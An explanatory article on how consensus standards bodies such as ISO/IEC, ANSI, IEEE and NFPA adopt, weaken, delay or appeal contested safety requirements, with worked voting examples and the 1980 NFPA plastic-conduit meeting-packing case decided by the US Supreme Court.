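# How consensus standards bodies handle safety requirements that some members oppose

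## What consensus standards are and why their safety requirements are contested

A technical standard sets common rules for a product, process or service, such as the load a chair has to hold, the shape of a plug or the records a laboratory keeps. Governments write some standards, but many come from private organisations that adopt them by consensus, meaning general agreement reached after the participants have considered objections. A standard can pass even if some members still oppose part of it. Safety requirements often meet opposition because the voting members usually include companies that would have to redesign their products.

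A safety standard for a consumer product consists mostly of performance tests. *You Can Help*, a guide for the public from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), gives the example of an office chair. The standard sets the weight the chair must hold, and the manufacturer decides how to make it strong enough.

### Who writes standards and who pays for them

A standards developer is the organisation that hosts the meetings, organises the ballots and publishes the standard, but volunteers write the text. According to CPSC, people from industry do much of this work, alongside consumer advocates, injured people and their families, government staff, testing laboratories and academics. Most developers charge for membership and sell the finished standards to cover their expenses.

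European standards developers are funded by the same two sources plus some public money, according to *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) by the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC. The paper adds that most experts in every field come from industry. ANEC and BEUC are campaigning for more influence for groups like themselves, but the American regulator gives much the same account on this point.

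Much of the cost of developing a standard doesn't appear in the standards body's accounts. Experts volunteer their time, and an employer with a product at stake usually pays for their travel. A consumer group that wants to follow the same committee for several years has to find other funding.

Standards bodies differ in who votes. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the members are national bodies, one per country. Each country also has one vote in JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee for information technology. National bodies that join a committee as P-members must vote on its drafts, while observers may attend and comment. The experts who write the drafts in working groups act in a personal capacity. A company that dislikes a draft must therefore persuade its own national body, and preferably several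 others. These rules come from the Directives, Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2026) issued as the first single rulebook for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. It took effect on 5 October 2026, according to a briefing by 濱岡 (2026), *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*.

IEEE, an association of engineers best known for the Wi-Fi standards, and SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles, have no national delegations. SAE's committee members vote as individuals. Individuals also vote in some IEEE projects, while in others the voters are companies and other organisations.

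The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US standards developers and approves their documents as American National Standards if the process was fair. It does not write standards itself. To keep accreditation, a developer must open participation to everyone with a direct and material interest, prevent any one interest from dominating, seek a balance of interests, answer written objections and offer an appeal (ANSI, 2025).

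### Mandatory and informative text

Only some sentences in a standard are binding. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021) gives certain verbs fixed meanings to show which ones are. "Shall" marks a requirement, which users have to meet to claim that they conform to the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature, and not for the standard's own requirements. The table applies these rules to an invented clause about an electric heater.

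| Form | Example | What a manufacturer has to do to conform |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The heater shall switch off within 5 seconds of tipping over. | Meet it |
| Recommendation | The heater should switch off within 5 seconds of tipping over. | Nothing |
| Permission | The heater may have a tip-over switch. | Nothing |
| Note | NOTE Some heaters have a tip-over switch. | Nothing |
| Informative annex | A full test method for tip-over switches | Nothing, even where the annex uses "shall" |

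A normative annex has the same force as the main text of a standard, while an informative annex only helps the reader. An informative annex may still contain an optional test worded as a requirement, but a manufacturer can ignore the test and still conform. Readers can identify the kind of annex by the label "(normative)" or "(informative)" under its heading and by the way the main text refers to it.

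A committee that cannot agree on a requirement can therefore keep nearly all of its text but make it a recommendation. This compromise appeals to both sides because the supporters see their work published and may hope to make it a requirement in the next edition, while the opponents can go on selling the same heater. A recommendation still has some value, since a large buyer can write it into a contract, but it does not protect the customers of a manufacturer that ignores it.

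If a draft lacks the support it needs to become an International Standard, ISO or IEC can publish it as a Technical Specification, which may still contain requirements. A Technical Report is a collection of information and cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

ISO/IEC drafting rules also permit only requirements that someone can verify objectively. They exclude phrases such as "sufficiently strong", as well as any requirement for a product's stability, reliability or lifetime when no known test can check it in a reasonably short time. This keeps empty promises out of standards, but it also gives opponents of a safety requirement a legitimate objection whenever people understand a hazard before anyone has a good test for it.

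### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard becomes binding only when a contract or law refers to it. Legislators in North America and Europe routinely write such references into law.

In the United States, the general policy on consensus standards rests on the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, from the federal standards institute NIST, describes their aim as greater federal reliance on voluntary consensus standards. Under the current circular (OMB 2016), agencies must use such standards in their rules and purchases instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must report its reasons. The main argument for the policy is that it saves money,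 because without private standards the government would have to hire many more experts.

The exception is wide because OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purpose, and lists the level of protection for health and safety among the factors to weigh. An agency that finds a private standard too weak can therefore reject it if the agency is willing to do the work and defend the result.

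The CPSC has less freedom. Congress created it in 1972 with broad power to write mandatory safety standards as an alternative to industry self-regulation, and the original act did not mention voluntary standards, as CPSC's *Commission Involvement in Voluntary Standards* (2006) recounts. In 1981 Congress changed course. Under the U.S. Code, *15 USC 2056*, the CPSC must now rely on a voluntary standard, and refrain from writing its own, whenever two conditions hold:

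- compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury;
- substantial compliance with it is likely.

A companion provision, published on govinfo, extends the duty to rules in progress. If someone responds to the CPSC's notice of a planned rule by submitting a standard that satisfies both conditions, the CPSC has to end the proceeding.

This arrangement shapes many American disputes. Manufacturers can avoid a federal rule by agreeing on an adequate standard, so they have an incentive to agree but much less reason to go beyond what the CPSC would accept. The statute sets no numerical threshold for "adequately", so a dispute over a clause in a private committee is often also about whether the government may act.

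In 2008, Congress reversed the incentive for cribs, high chairs and other durable products for infants and toddlers. The *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act* directs the CPSC to issue mandatory rules that are substantially the same as the voluntary standard, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk. For these products, a voluntary standard cannot prevent regulation and instead sets the minimum for it. In October 2024, the CPSC used this power to publish a rule for nursing pillows that is stricter than the standard of ASTM International, a large US standards developer.

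Such departures are rare compared with the volume of private standards work. In the year to September 2025, CPSC staff took part in standards work on 92 products, product areas or hazards, according to the *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report*. The report lists four federal standards that the agency uses in place of voluntary ones. They cover nursing pillows, candle wicks containing lead, labels on packages of button batteries, and bunk beds, for which the federal rule goes further than ASTM's standard to prevent children from becoming trapped.

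For building, electrical and fire safety, private developers publish model codes that states and cities adopt as law, often with amendments and sometimes an edition or two behind. A company or trade association that loses in the developer's committee can try again when each state considers the code, and so can supporters of a requirement the committee rejected.

In the European Union, a law first sets out essential requirements in general terms. The European Commission then asks one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the technical detail in a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities take them to meet the matching part of the law. Manufacturers may prove compliance in some other way,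 but ANEC and BEUC describe the standard as often the easiest and cheapest route.

According to the Commission, more than 3,600 harmonised standards were produced over three decades. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, in the *James Elliott* case, that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", although private bodies write the text and hold the copyright. A compromise in a European committee can therefore determine what a legal duty requires in practice. The EU's AI Act also relies on harmonised standards.

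### Why members oppose safety requirements

Cost is the most obvious reason safety requirements are contested. ISO and IEC acknowledge in their drafting rules a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market will pay for. A two-dollar part adds two million dollars to the cost of making a million heaters, and a small manufacturer may find the testing harder to afford than the part. The manufacturer knows the cost in advance and either absorbs it or passes it on to customers, who may buy a cheaper heater instead. The people who benefit will never learn that they would otherwise have had a fire. This difference alone would lead manufacturers to attend committee meetings more than the people the requirement protects.

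Patents add a dispute about who collects royalties. ANSI has no objection in principle to standards that require patented technology if there are technical reasons for it. Once the standard's developer learns of such a patent, the patent holder has to assure the developer that licences will be available, for example on reasonable terms free of unfair discrimination. The word "reasonable" does not set a price. A manufacturer may accept that a safety device works but still refuse to vote for a standard that would make it pay royalties to a competitor.

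Liability for older products is a less obvious concern. When a standard starts to require a feature, people injured by earlier models can point to the new clause as a sign that those models were defective. A company with twenty million units in use may worry more about those units than about next year's production.

Requirements can also decide which of two rival materials or designs stays on the market. ISO and IEC try to limit this by preferring requirements for how a product performs over requirements for how it is designed. In their example, a standard for tables should set a test of stability and strength rather than require four wooden legs. This helps, but whoever chooses the test and the pass mark can still favour one product. Commercial interest can motivate support for a requirement as well as opposition, since the maker of a safety device gains a captive market when a standard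 requires it.

Other objections concern whether a requirement would improve safety. Injury statistics often record that a product was involved in an accident but not how the accident happened, so it may be unclear whether the proposed feature would have prevented it. A laboratory test may be a poor guide to what happens in a home. Regulators raise such doubts too. The CPSC declined to rely on a Voices of Safety International standard for lead in candle wicks because it found the standard technically unsound. A new feature can also create a new hazard, as early air bags did in American cars, where they saved many lives but killed some children and small adults.

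These objections deserve an answer even when the objector has money at stake. Manufacturers often know more than anyone else about how their products fail, and an engineer can be right that a test is bad while also being glad to save money. Motive is hard to establish from minutes and ballot comments, but conduct is easier to observe. An objection is more credible if people with no commercial interest share it, or if the objector offers a better test and drops the objection once the data are in. An objector who responds to each new study by demanding another earns less trust, though sometimes the studies are poor.

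### Four outcomes

A contested requirement is *kept* if the published standard includes it as mandatory text with its substance intact. The wording may change, as long as any product that would have failed the original clause still fails the final one.

A proposed safety requirement is *weakened* if the standard requires less than the proposal did. The committee may have changed "shall" to "should" or moved the clause to a note or an informative annex. It may also have kept the "shall" but relaxed the numerical limit, added exemptions or narrowed the range of products covered. In the extreme case, it deleted the requirement.

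A requirement is *delayed* if further ballots, appeals or research postpone the decision, or if the committee approves it with a distant effective date. If the hazard injures people every year, injuries that the requirement could prevent continue during the delay. This harm can be hard to see in the record because the final text may be as strong as the first draft.

Finally, a requirement has *moved to another forum* when its supporters or opponents take the dispute to a regulator, a legislature, a court or a competing standards developer. They usually do this because they lost a vote, though some do it before any vote takes place.

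A dispute can have more than one of these outcomes. A committee may delay a requirement for five years and then adopt a weaker version, and a legislature may later impose the original. The classification therefore depends on when one looks, and on whether one follows the text of a single standard or the protection people end up with.

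## The rules on voting, balance, objections and appeals

Suppose a consumer group wants to make the heater clause from the previous section a requirement: the heater shall switch off within 5 seconds of tipping over. Several manufacturers object. The clause must get through a proposal, a drafting group, a ballot, usually a second ballot and a final approval, and the losing side may then appeal. The main standards developers all follow roughly this sequence, but their rules differ enough that the same thirty votes can pass the clause at one and defeat it at another.

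ANSI publishes its conditions for accreditation as the *Essential Requirements*, and each developer writes its own procedures to meet them. The January 2025 edition is still in force unchanged, as ANSI (2026) reminded developers in February. If a developer's procedures differ from ANSI's requirements, ANSI's requirements prevail. For example, NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) state that ANSI's requirements control on procedure and policy. The requirements apply only to documents intended as American National Standards. SAE is accredited by ANSI, so it must meet the requirements for those documents, but its own rules govern the rest.

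A single rulebook for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 has replaced their separate supplements (ISO, 2026; ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A heater clause at IEC and a software clause at JTC 1 now go through the same votes. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs IEEE's standards work, and most of the rules for a contested clause are in its *Standards Board Operations Manual*.

### Putting the clause on the agenda

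A company or local consumer group that wants a new ISO or IEC standard has to persuade a national body to propose it, or one of the few other eligible proposers, such as an outside organisation in close formal liaison with the committee. The P-members then have 12 weeks to vote by correspondence, or 8 if the chair shortens the period.

Under the ISO/IEC rules, two-thirds of the P-members voting have to approve a new project. At least four of the members in favour must also promise an expert, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 P-members. A proposal can therefore win its vote and still fail because too few members offer experts. A member that votes no has to give a reason for its vote to count, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good. If a safety clause would widen the scope of an existing project, the committee has to confirm the change by another two-thirds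 vote.

American developers announce a new project in ANSI's bulletin, *Standards Action*. Anyone then has 30 days to complain that the proposed standard would duplicate or conflict with an existing one. If someone does, the developer must organise a meeting of the interested groups within 90 days, but the developer is not bound by the outcome. ANSI also lets a developer abandon all or part of a proposed standard at its own discretion, without a vote of the consensus body, so a developer could drop the heater clause before anyone has voted on it.

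ISO and IEC now cancel a project automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. The limit keeps projects from dragging on, but it also gives opponents a reason to stall. As the deadline approaches, supporters may accept a weaker clause to save the rest of the document. At IEEE the initial limit is four years, and IEEE SA may extend it by one or more years.

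### Drafting and sustained opposition

An ISO or IEC working group drafts by consensus and sends its recommendations to the parent committee. The committee then circulates a committee draft for comment for 8 to 16 weeks. Members do not routinely vote on this draft. The chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus and decides whether to send the text to all national bodies as a draft international standard (DIS).

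The chair can also skip the committee draft stage. The new rules no longer require a committee decision to do this, a change ISO presents as a way to move faster where appropriate. ISO/IEC advise against skipping the stage if doing so could compromise consensus. It usually would for a contested safety clause, because this stage is the main opportunity for countries to negotiate the text before they settle their positions and vote.

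The official definition of consensus rules out "sustained opposition" to substantial issues by an important part of the concerned interests. An objection has to meet several conditions to qualify:

- someone has expressed it at a meeting with minutes;
- an important part of the interest concerned maintains it;
- it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed.

If every heater manufacturer on the committee keeps opposing the tip-over clause, the chair will find it hard to deny that the opposition is sustained. Denying it is easier if only one manufacturer out of fifteen objects. Most cases fall between these two, and the committee's leadership decides what the "concerned interest" is and how large a part of it counts as important.

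When the leadership finds sustained opposition, it must hear the objectors and try in good faith to resolve the dispute. If that fails, the chair can record the objection and move on, because ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. If the chair doubts whether there is consensus on a revised draft, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough.

This leaves much to one person's judgement. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position. If two P-members disagree with the plan for a draft after the comments are in, the committee must discuss it at a meeting, and opponents can also appeal. But once the DIS ballot begins, the concept of sustained opposition no longer applies, and only the vote count matters.

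When participants argue about cost at this stage, IEEE SA allows them to compare the relative costs of technical approaches, for example as percentages, but not to discuss the products' selling prices. A manufacturer may argue that a tip-over switch would raise the cost of a heater design by 4%, but it may not tell competitors what it plans to charge for the heater, since that could breach competition law.

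### Who holds the votes

The consumer group's prospects depend heavily on who sits on the consensus body. American developers sort voters into interest categories. ANSI tells them to consider at least producers, users and a "general interest" category for people who fit nowhere else, and suggests others, such as consumers, retailers, insurers, labour, regulators and testing laboratories. A voter's category normally depends on the business of the employer or sponsor they represent, so a consultant paid by a heater company to attend cannot simply register as a member of the public.

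Under ANSI's criteria for balance, no interest category may make up more than one-third of a consensus body that deals with safety standards. For other standards, no category may have a majority. ANSI introduces both limits with the word "historically", and the underlying rule is only that the process "should" have a balance of interests. If a body exceeds the limits and ANSI's Executive Standards Council has not approved another formula for it, the developer only has to seek out the missing groups, so the body may stay unbalanced if nobody comes forward.

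The soft wording dates back to at least ANSI (2008), which already called the criteria historical and did not yet spell out a duty of outreach for unbalanced bodies. A 2018 proposal would have created separate ANSI requirements for health and safety standards, but the 2025 edition covers every subject in one rulebook, with a few special provisions for safety. For example, a developer may put some mature standards on a ten-year review cycle, but not those related to safety or health.

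ANSI is firmer about dominance, which it prohibits. Dominance means that one interest category, organisation or person uses superior strength, leverage or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. A large share of the seats is therefore evidence of dominance but does not prove it. The developer needs to test for dominance only if an affected party alleges it in writing, so whoever feels shut out has to notice the problem, document it and complain about colleagues they will keep working with.

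At IEEE the one-third limit is mandatory and applies to every standard, whether or not it concerns safety. IEEE SA requires the responsible committee to ensure balance before the ballot opens and to watch for signs of dominance without waiting for a complaint. But in a ballot of individuals, voters choose their own category based on their technical background, which may not reflect who employs them.

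When individuals vote, as they also do at SAE, several employees of one company may each have a vote. IEEE voters must disclose their affiliations and can lose their voting rights for hiding them. This is less of a problem in IEEE projects where organisations vote, because each organisation has one vote and its representative must declare that the organisation is not knowingly funding another voter to influence the result. IEEE used both methods during the dispute over 802.20, a mobile broadband standard.

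ISO, IEC and JTC 1 give each country one equal vote, unlike the European bodies, which give some countries' votes more weight. Their ballots have no interest categories. Each national body is responsible for balance and has to take account of all relevant interests in its country before it votes. A heater manufacturer with subsidiaries in twelve countries can take part in twelve national discussions, while a consumer group may be able to afford to take part in only one.

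Whether one interest group can block a clause depends on both the one-third limit on its seats and the voting threshold. Suppose manufacturers hold 10 seats in a body of 30, the most that the safety criterion allows. If all 10 vote against the heater clause and the other 20 vote for it, approval is 66.7%, which just meets a two-thirds rule, so the manufacturers cannot block the clause by themselves. If one supporter abstains, approval falls to 19 out of 29, or 65.5%, and the clause fails. Under a 75% rule, the 10 manufacturers can block the clause even when everyone else votes for it.

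### Counting the ballot

ANSI lets standards developers propose their own voting methods. It gives one example that would meet its requirements, in which a majority of the consensus body takes part, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no approve.

IEEE SA requires at least 75% approval, counting only yes votes and no votes with comments. At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, and the process is invalid if 30% or more of the returned ballots are abstentions.

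ISO and IEC apply the same two tests to a draft international standard (DIS) and to the final draft. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members (P-members) must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

In this example, 30 voters decide on the heater standard with the tip-over clause included. Twenty vote yes, eight vote no with technical reasons, and two abstain. For the ISO/IEC column below, we assume all 30 are P-members.

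| What the opponents do | Yes–no votes | ANSI's example: at least 66.7% yes | IEEE: at least 75% yes | ISO/IEC: at least 66.7% yes and at most 25% no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight vote no with reasons | 20–8 | Passes (71.4%) | Fails (71.4%) | Fails (28.6% no) |
| One switches to yes | 21–7 | Passes (75.0%) | Passes (75.0%) | Passes (25.0% no) |
| One abstains | 20–7 | Passes (74.1%) | Fails (74.1%) | Fails (25.9% no) |
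| One votes no without reasons | 20–8 under ANSI's example, 20–7 elsewhere | Passes (71.4%) | Fails (74.1%) | Fails (25.9% no) |
| Two abstain | 20–6 | Passes (76.9%) | Passes (76.9%) | Passes (23.1% no) |

A two-thirds rule requires two supporters for every opponent, and a 75% rule requires three. Eight opponents can therefore block as many as 23 supporters at IEEE, but only 15 under ANSI's example. Converting an opponent does more than getting one to abstain, because it also adds a supporter. It would take two abstentions to get the same draft through.

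At IEEE and ISO, a negative vote without written reasons has the same effect as an abstention. ANSI's example makes no exception for such votes, and the table counts them. Excluding them would not change the result in this case.

The two ISO/IEC tests apply to different groups of voters. Every national body may vote on a DIS, even if it takes no part in the committee, but only P-members' votes count towards the two-thirds test. Suppose 20 P-members split 13 to 7 in favour and ten other countries all vote yes. Only 7 of the 30 votes (23.3%) are negative, which is within the limit, but the draft fails because only 65% of the P-members approved it. Conversely, negative votes from countries that never attended a meeting can block a draft that most P-members want.

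The eight opponents may not be able to keep the heater clause from being published, because the committee can turn a failed DIS into a Technical Specification. That needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting but has no limit on negative votes. If the twenty supporters and eight opponents vote the same way again, the clause passes with 71.4%. The clause can keep its "shall", though regulators or buyers may be less willing to rely on a document that ranks below an International Standard.

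When a draft attracts many negative votes that nobody can resolve, IEEE has a comparable fallback, the trial-use standard, which lasts no more than three years.

The people who judge whether objections are valid may determine the result of a ballot. At IEEE, a comment resolution group made up of members of the working group that wrote the draft handles the objections. If it finds that every comment behind a negative vote is out of scope, and tells the voter why, the vote may be treated as a negative vote without comment. Two such rulings would remove two negative votes from the count, changing 20–8 to 20–6 and a failed ballot to a successful one. IEEE SA provides some protection by requiring the working group to explain any such vote to a separate review committee.

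ISO and IEC have a different safeguard for comments that are not clearly technical. The committee manager has to contact the national body within two weeks, and if the two cannot agree, the question goes to the technical management board, which oversees all committees.

### What a developer owes a negative voter

When an opponent gives reasons, ANSI requires the developer to try to resolve each objection that concerns the proposal and to tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If they still disagree, the developer must tell the objector about the right to appeal. Members of the public who object during the comment period have the same rights, so a consumer group can get a written answer without a seat on the consensus body.

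ANSI considers an objection resolved only when the negative voter changes the vote or the commenter accepts the proposed solution. A standard can still go ahead with unresolved objections if it has enough votes. At ASTM, committees also vote on whether individual negative votes are persuasive.

The developer must then send each unresolved objection, the attempt to resolve it and any substantive change to the whole consensus body, whose members may respond, confirm their votes or change them. This step, called recirculation, allows a good argument from one engineer to reach the 29 other voters without the drafting group summarizing it first. IEEE SA requires the package to include the objector's name and exact words along with the group's reply. A recirculation ballot there lasts at least 10 days, compared with 30 for the first ballot.

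Recirculation also prevents the drafting group from weakening the clause without the voters noticing. ANSI defines a substantive change as one that directly and materially affects the use of the standard, and its first example is a change between "shall" and "should". If the drafting group makes the tip-over clause a recommendation to win over the manufacturers, it must show the change to the voters and open it to public comment. Supporters who voted for the original can then withdraw their votes.

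Once a draft reaches 75% approval, IEEE requires comments to concern text that has changed, text affected by the changes, or the subject of an unresolved negative vote. The group can leave other comments for a future edition. This keeps opponents from repeatedly raising new objections, but someone who discovers late that the 5-second limit is too slow to prevent a fire may also have to wait, unless an unresolved negative vote already covers the issue. A new comment that meets these limits and supports a negative vote forces another round of voting.

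ISO and IEC have no exact equivalent of the American recirculation. The committee has to respond to every comment on the DIS and make every attempt to resolve negative votes, and the national bodies receive a report with all the comments and the secretariat's observations. If the draft fails, the committee can revise it for another ballot, lasting eight weeks, take it back to the committee stage, turn it into a Technical Specification or cancel the project. If it passes but needs technical changes, the chair can send it out as a final draft, or hold one more DIS ballot first.

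National bodies may not vote yes on condition that the committee makes a change. A country that supports the heater standard but considers its tip-over clause too weak can either vote yes and hope the committee acts on its comment, or vote no and help the opponents who want no clause at all. Some votes against a safety standard may therefore come from members who want it to be stricter, and the vote total does not show how many.

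### Final approval

In the final ISO/IEC ballot, national bodies have six weeks to vote on the final draft, under the same two tests as before. Nobody can make technical changes at this stage, and the committee keeps any further comments for the next review of the standard. If the DIS passed and needed no technical changes, it goes to publication without this ballot.

Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, a separate review committee of 12 to 15 members examines whether the ballot shows consensus and whether the working group followed the rules. The committee receives the unresolved negative votes, along with the reasons for them and the replies. It then advises the Standards Board, where approval requires a yes vote from at least 75% of the voting members present. IEEE SA nevertheless tells committees not to hold a draft back for long just to win over the last opponents, because it sees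 an obligation to the majority to publish quickly.

ANSI's Board of Standards Review performs a similar check when a developer submits a standard with objections outstanding. It mainly asks whether the developer followed its accredited procedure, reached consensus and tried to resolve the objections. On paper, its review goes beyond procedure, because it must also refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest, contains unfair provisions or is unsuitable for national use. Some developers with a strong record, which ANSI calls Audited Designators, approve their own documents as American National Standards without this review, subject to regular audits.

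A developer that needs a standard quickly may be able to issue a provisional American National Standard. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes, and the ballot can be as short as two weeks. The developer has to show voters the comments but does not have to try to resolve them or offer an appeal. It has to start the ordinary process within 45 days of approving the provisional standard, which expires after two years at the latest. In principle, this would suit a newly discovered hazard, because a safety requirement could take effect while members still disagreed about it.

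### Appeals

Manufacturers who lose a vote on a safety requirement at an American standards developer must appeal to the developer first. They have to show that an action or failure to act under the procedure has harmed them or will harm them. The developer may charge a reasonable fee, but must let them request a waiver. It can't submit the standard to ANSI for approval until the appeals process has ended, so even a weak appeal delays the requirement.

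The next appeal is to ANSI. Its Board of Standards Review hears appeals against the approval of a standard, and its Executive Standards Council handles complaints about Audited Designators. ANSI's Appeals Board can hear challenges to some decisions by either body.

An appeal at IEEE begins with the committee responsible for the project. An appellant who loses there has 30 days to file with the Standards Board. Within 20 days of receiving the appeal, two senior officers of the Board, normally its current and past chairs, must dismiss it for lack of a plausible case, send it to a panel for a hearing, or refer it to the Board of Governors, which directs the association under IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*. If the complaint is technical, IEEE SA has them return it with the advice to submit a technical comment during the ballot, which is little help to someone whose comment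 the group has already rejected.

Only national bodies can appeal at ISO and IEC, so a manufacturer or consumer group again needs a national body to act for it. An appeal against a subcommittee goes to its parent committee, which is JTC 1 for JTC 1's subcommittees. It can then go to the technical management board, and after that to the ISO Council or the IEC Board, whose decision is final. The national body has eight weeks to appeal at each level. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final ballot.

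ISO and IEC allow appeals on technical as well as administrative matters. A P-member may argue that a committee broke the rules or that its action was not in the best interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. A country could in theory appeal on the ground that dropping the tip-over clause will cause fires. But an appeal about a decision on a new proposal or a draft is admissible only if it involves a question of principle or if the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. A dispute over whether the limit should be 5 seconds or 10 would probably not qualify.

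There are good reasons to keep technical merit out of appeals. An appeal panel is a few people who may know nothing about heaters, and they would be overruling voters who have studied the question for two or three years. If panels could reconsider technical decisions, every losing side with money for lawyers would have a reason to appeal, and the ballot would settle little. Panels can judge procedural questions much more reliably, such as whether the developer answered a comment or left a group off the mailing list.

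A standards body can follow its procedures perfectly and still produce a weak standard. If the drafting group answers the consumer group's objection on time and with reasons, circulates it to all the voters and then wins the ballot, the consumer group has no grounds for appeal, even if the reasons were poor. But ANSI treats whether a technical issue received due process as a procedural question, so an appellant can complain that nobody considered its fire tests, though not that the voters drew the wrong conclusion from them. Developers may choose to hear technical appeals, but ANSI does not require them to.

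A party harmed by an American National Standard can later ask ANSI to withdraw its approval because the standard is contrary to the public interest. This comes closest to an appeal on the merits. The party has to prove the harm and pay a filing fee, which ANSI may waive for hardship. If the request succeeded, ANSI would withdraw its approval of the whole heater standard but would not add the missing clause.

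## Plastic conduit at NFPA and mobile broadband at IEEE

A company that expects to lose a vote can recruit new voters instead of persuading the existing ones. Steel companies did this in 1980 at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes the electrical code that most American states adopt as law. The plastic conduit maker they outvoted sued one of them and won damages. In 2006, IEEE suspected that one interest had come to dominate its 802.20 working group, which was writing a mobile broadband standard, and intervened without waiting for a court to act.

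The IEEE case was a commercial dispute between backers of rival wireless technologies and had nothing to do with safety, but it shows how IEEE applied its rule against dominance.

### The vote on plastic conduit

Electricians run wires through walls and floors inside a protective tube called conduit. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made flexible conduit from PVC plastic, which competed with steel conduit. In 1978 Carlon asked NFPA to list the tubing as a permitted conduit in the National Electrical Code, a model code that NFPA revises every three years. At oral argument in the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), counsel said that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 had adopted it with amendments. Both sides agreed that without a listing Carlon could not sell the tubing in most places where the code was law.

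An NFPA panel first rejected the tubing, then approved it in December 1979. The approval still had to be upheld at the annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for at least 30 days could vote. Fewer than 800 of NFPA's 31,500 members voted on the tubing.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members shortly before the meeting. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which supported Carlon on the main legal question, says Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. They included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. With the other companies' recruits, the steel group had 230 new voters. *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* (Calkins, 1988) recounts that the group used walkie-talkies to manage them at the meeting in Boston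 in May 1980. Carlon's proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

If all 230 recruits voted no, the tubing would have been approved 390 to 164 without them, with 70% of the vote. The recruits were less than 1% of NFPA's membership but 29% of those who voted. A group of that size would not have exceeded even ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards, unless the steel industry had enough other people at the meeting to raise its share above a third.

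The steel companies argued that PVC tubing would endanger people in a fire, and the trial and appeals courts both found that there was scientific evidence of a hazard at the time. The companies also conceded that they wanted to exclude the product for commercial reasons. Justice Scalia noted at the argument that the jury had found they were motivated at least partly by a sincere belief in the danger. Carlon had the approval of NFPA's own panel. Carlon's lawyer told the court that the product was not unsafe, and that competitors could always find one scientist to raise a doubt about a rival's product.

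Manufacturers usually oppose stricter rules in safety disputes, but here they demanded one, because the code worked as a list of permitted products and the most cautious position was also the most profitable for them. The safety claim served to exclude a product, but it may also have been partly right, which made the manufacturers' motive harder to separate from their argument.

Carlon appealed to NFPA's Standards Council and then to its board of directors, which could consider new evidence, and lost both times. It then asked for a tentative interim amendment, which would have added the tubing before the next edition of the code. The directors refused, partly because they still doubted the tubing was safe. NFPA allowed the tubing in 1983 or 1984 (the lawyers gave different years), but only in buildings of up to three storeys. It dropped that limit in 1987, and Carlon could later refer customers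 to the tubing's own article in the code.

The three-storey limit suggests that the doubts about fire were more than a pretext, since NFPA still had them several years after the vote. It also shows that a compromise was available. Members who knew the subject might have reached it in 1980, but according to Carlon's lawyer, the recruits took no part in the debate and had come only to vote no.

### What the courts decided

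Carlon sued Allied and NFPA in October 1981 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and later dropped its claims against NFPA. The jury found that Allied had broken none of NFPA's rules and that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal, but also that packing the meeting had subverted NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. The trial judge thought these findings were consistent because the jury could consider the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

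In June 1986 the judge set the verdict aside anyway under the Noerr doctrine. The doctrine is named after a 1961 case over a deceptive publicity campaign that railroads had run to obtain laws against the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even dishonest ones. Allied argued that its conduct deserved the same protection because states adopted the electrical code almost automatically, and the judge agreed that NFPA was "akin to a legislature". The appeals court reversed this decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1988.

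Calkins explains that the majority separated two kinds of harm. If a government adopts a rule that hurts a competitor, whoever asked for the rule is immune. If private conduct hurts the competitor directly, it is protected only when the harm is "incidental" to a valid effort to influence the government, and whether the effort is valid depends on its context and nature. Allied's conduct, which the court called "commercial activity with a political impact", failed this test because Allied did more than lobby NFPA. It took part in the decision itself through its recruits, inside a private association whose members included its competitors.

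The ruling therefore covered only part of Carlon's losses. The court accepted that the award was for sales lost because the tubing's absence from the code had damaged its reputation, not for sales lost because states had made the code law. Allied's lawyer objected that nobody had presented evidence separating the two. Carlon had given up any claim for losses caused by states adopting the code, which may well have been the larger share, given how many states did so.

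Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He complained that the majority kept repeating the words "context and nature" without saying what they meant, so participants could not know in advance which conduct might make them liable. The dissenters feared that the threat of triple damages would harm the work of the more than 400 private organisations writing model codes.

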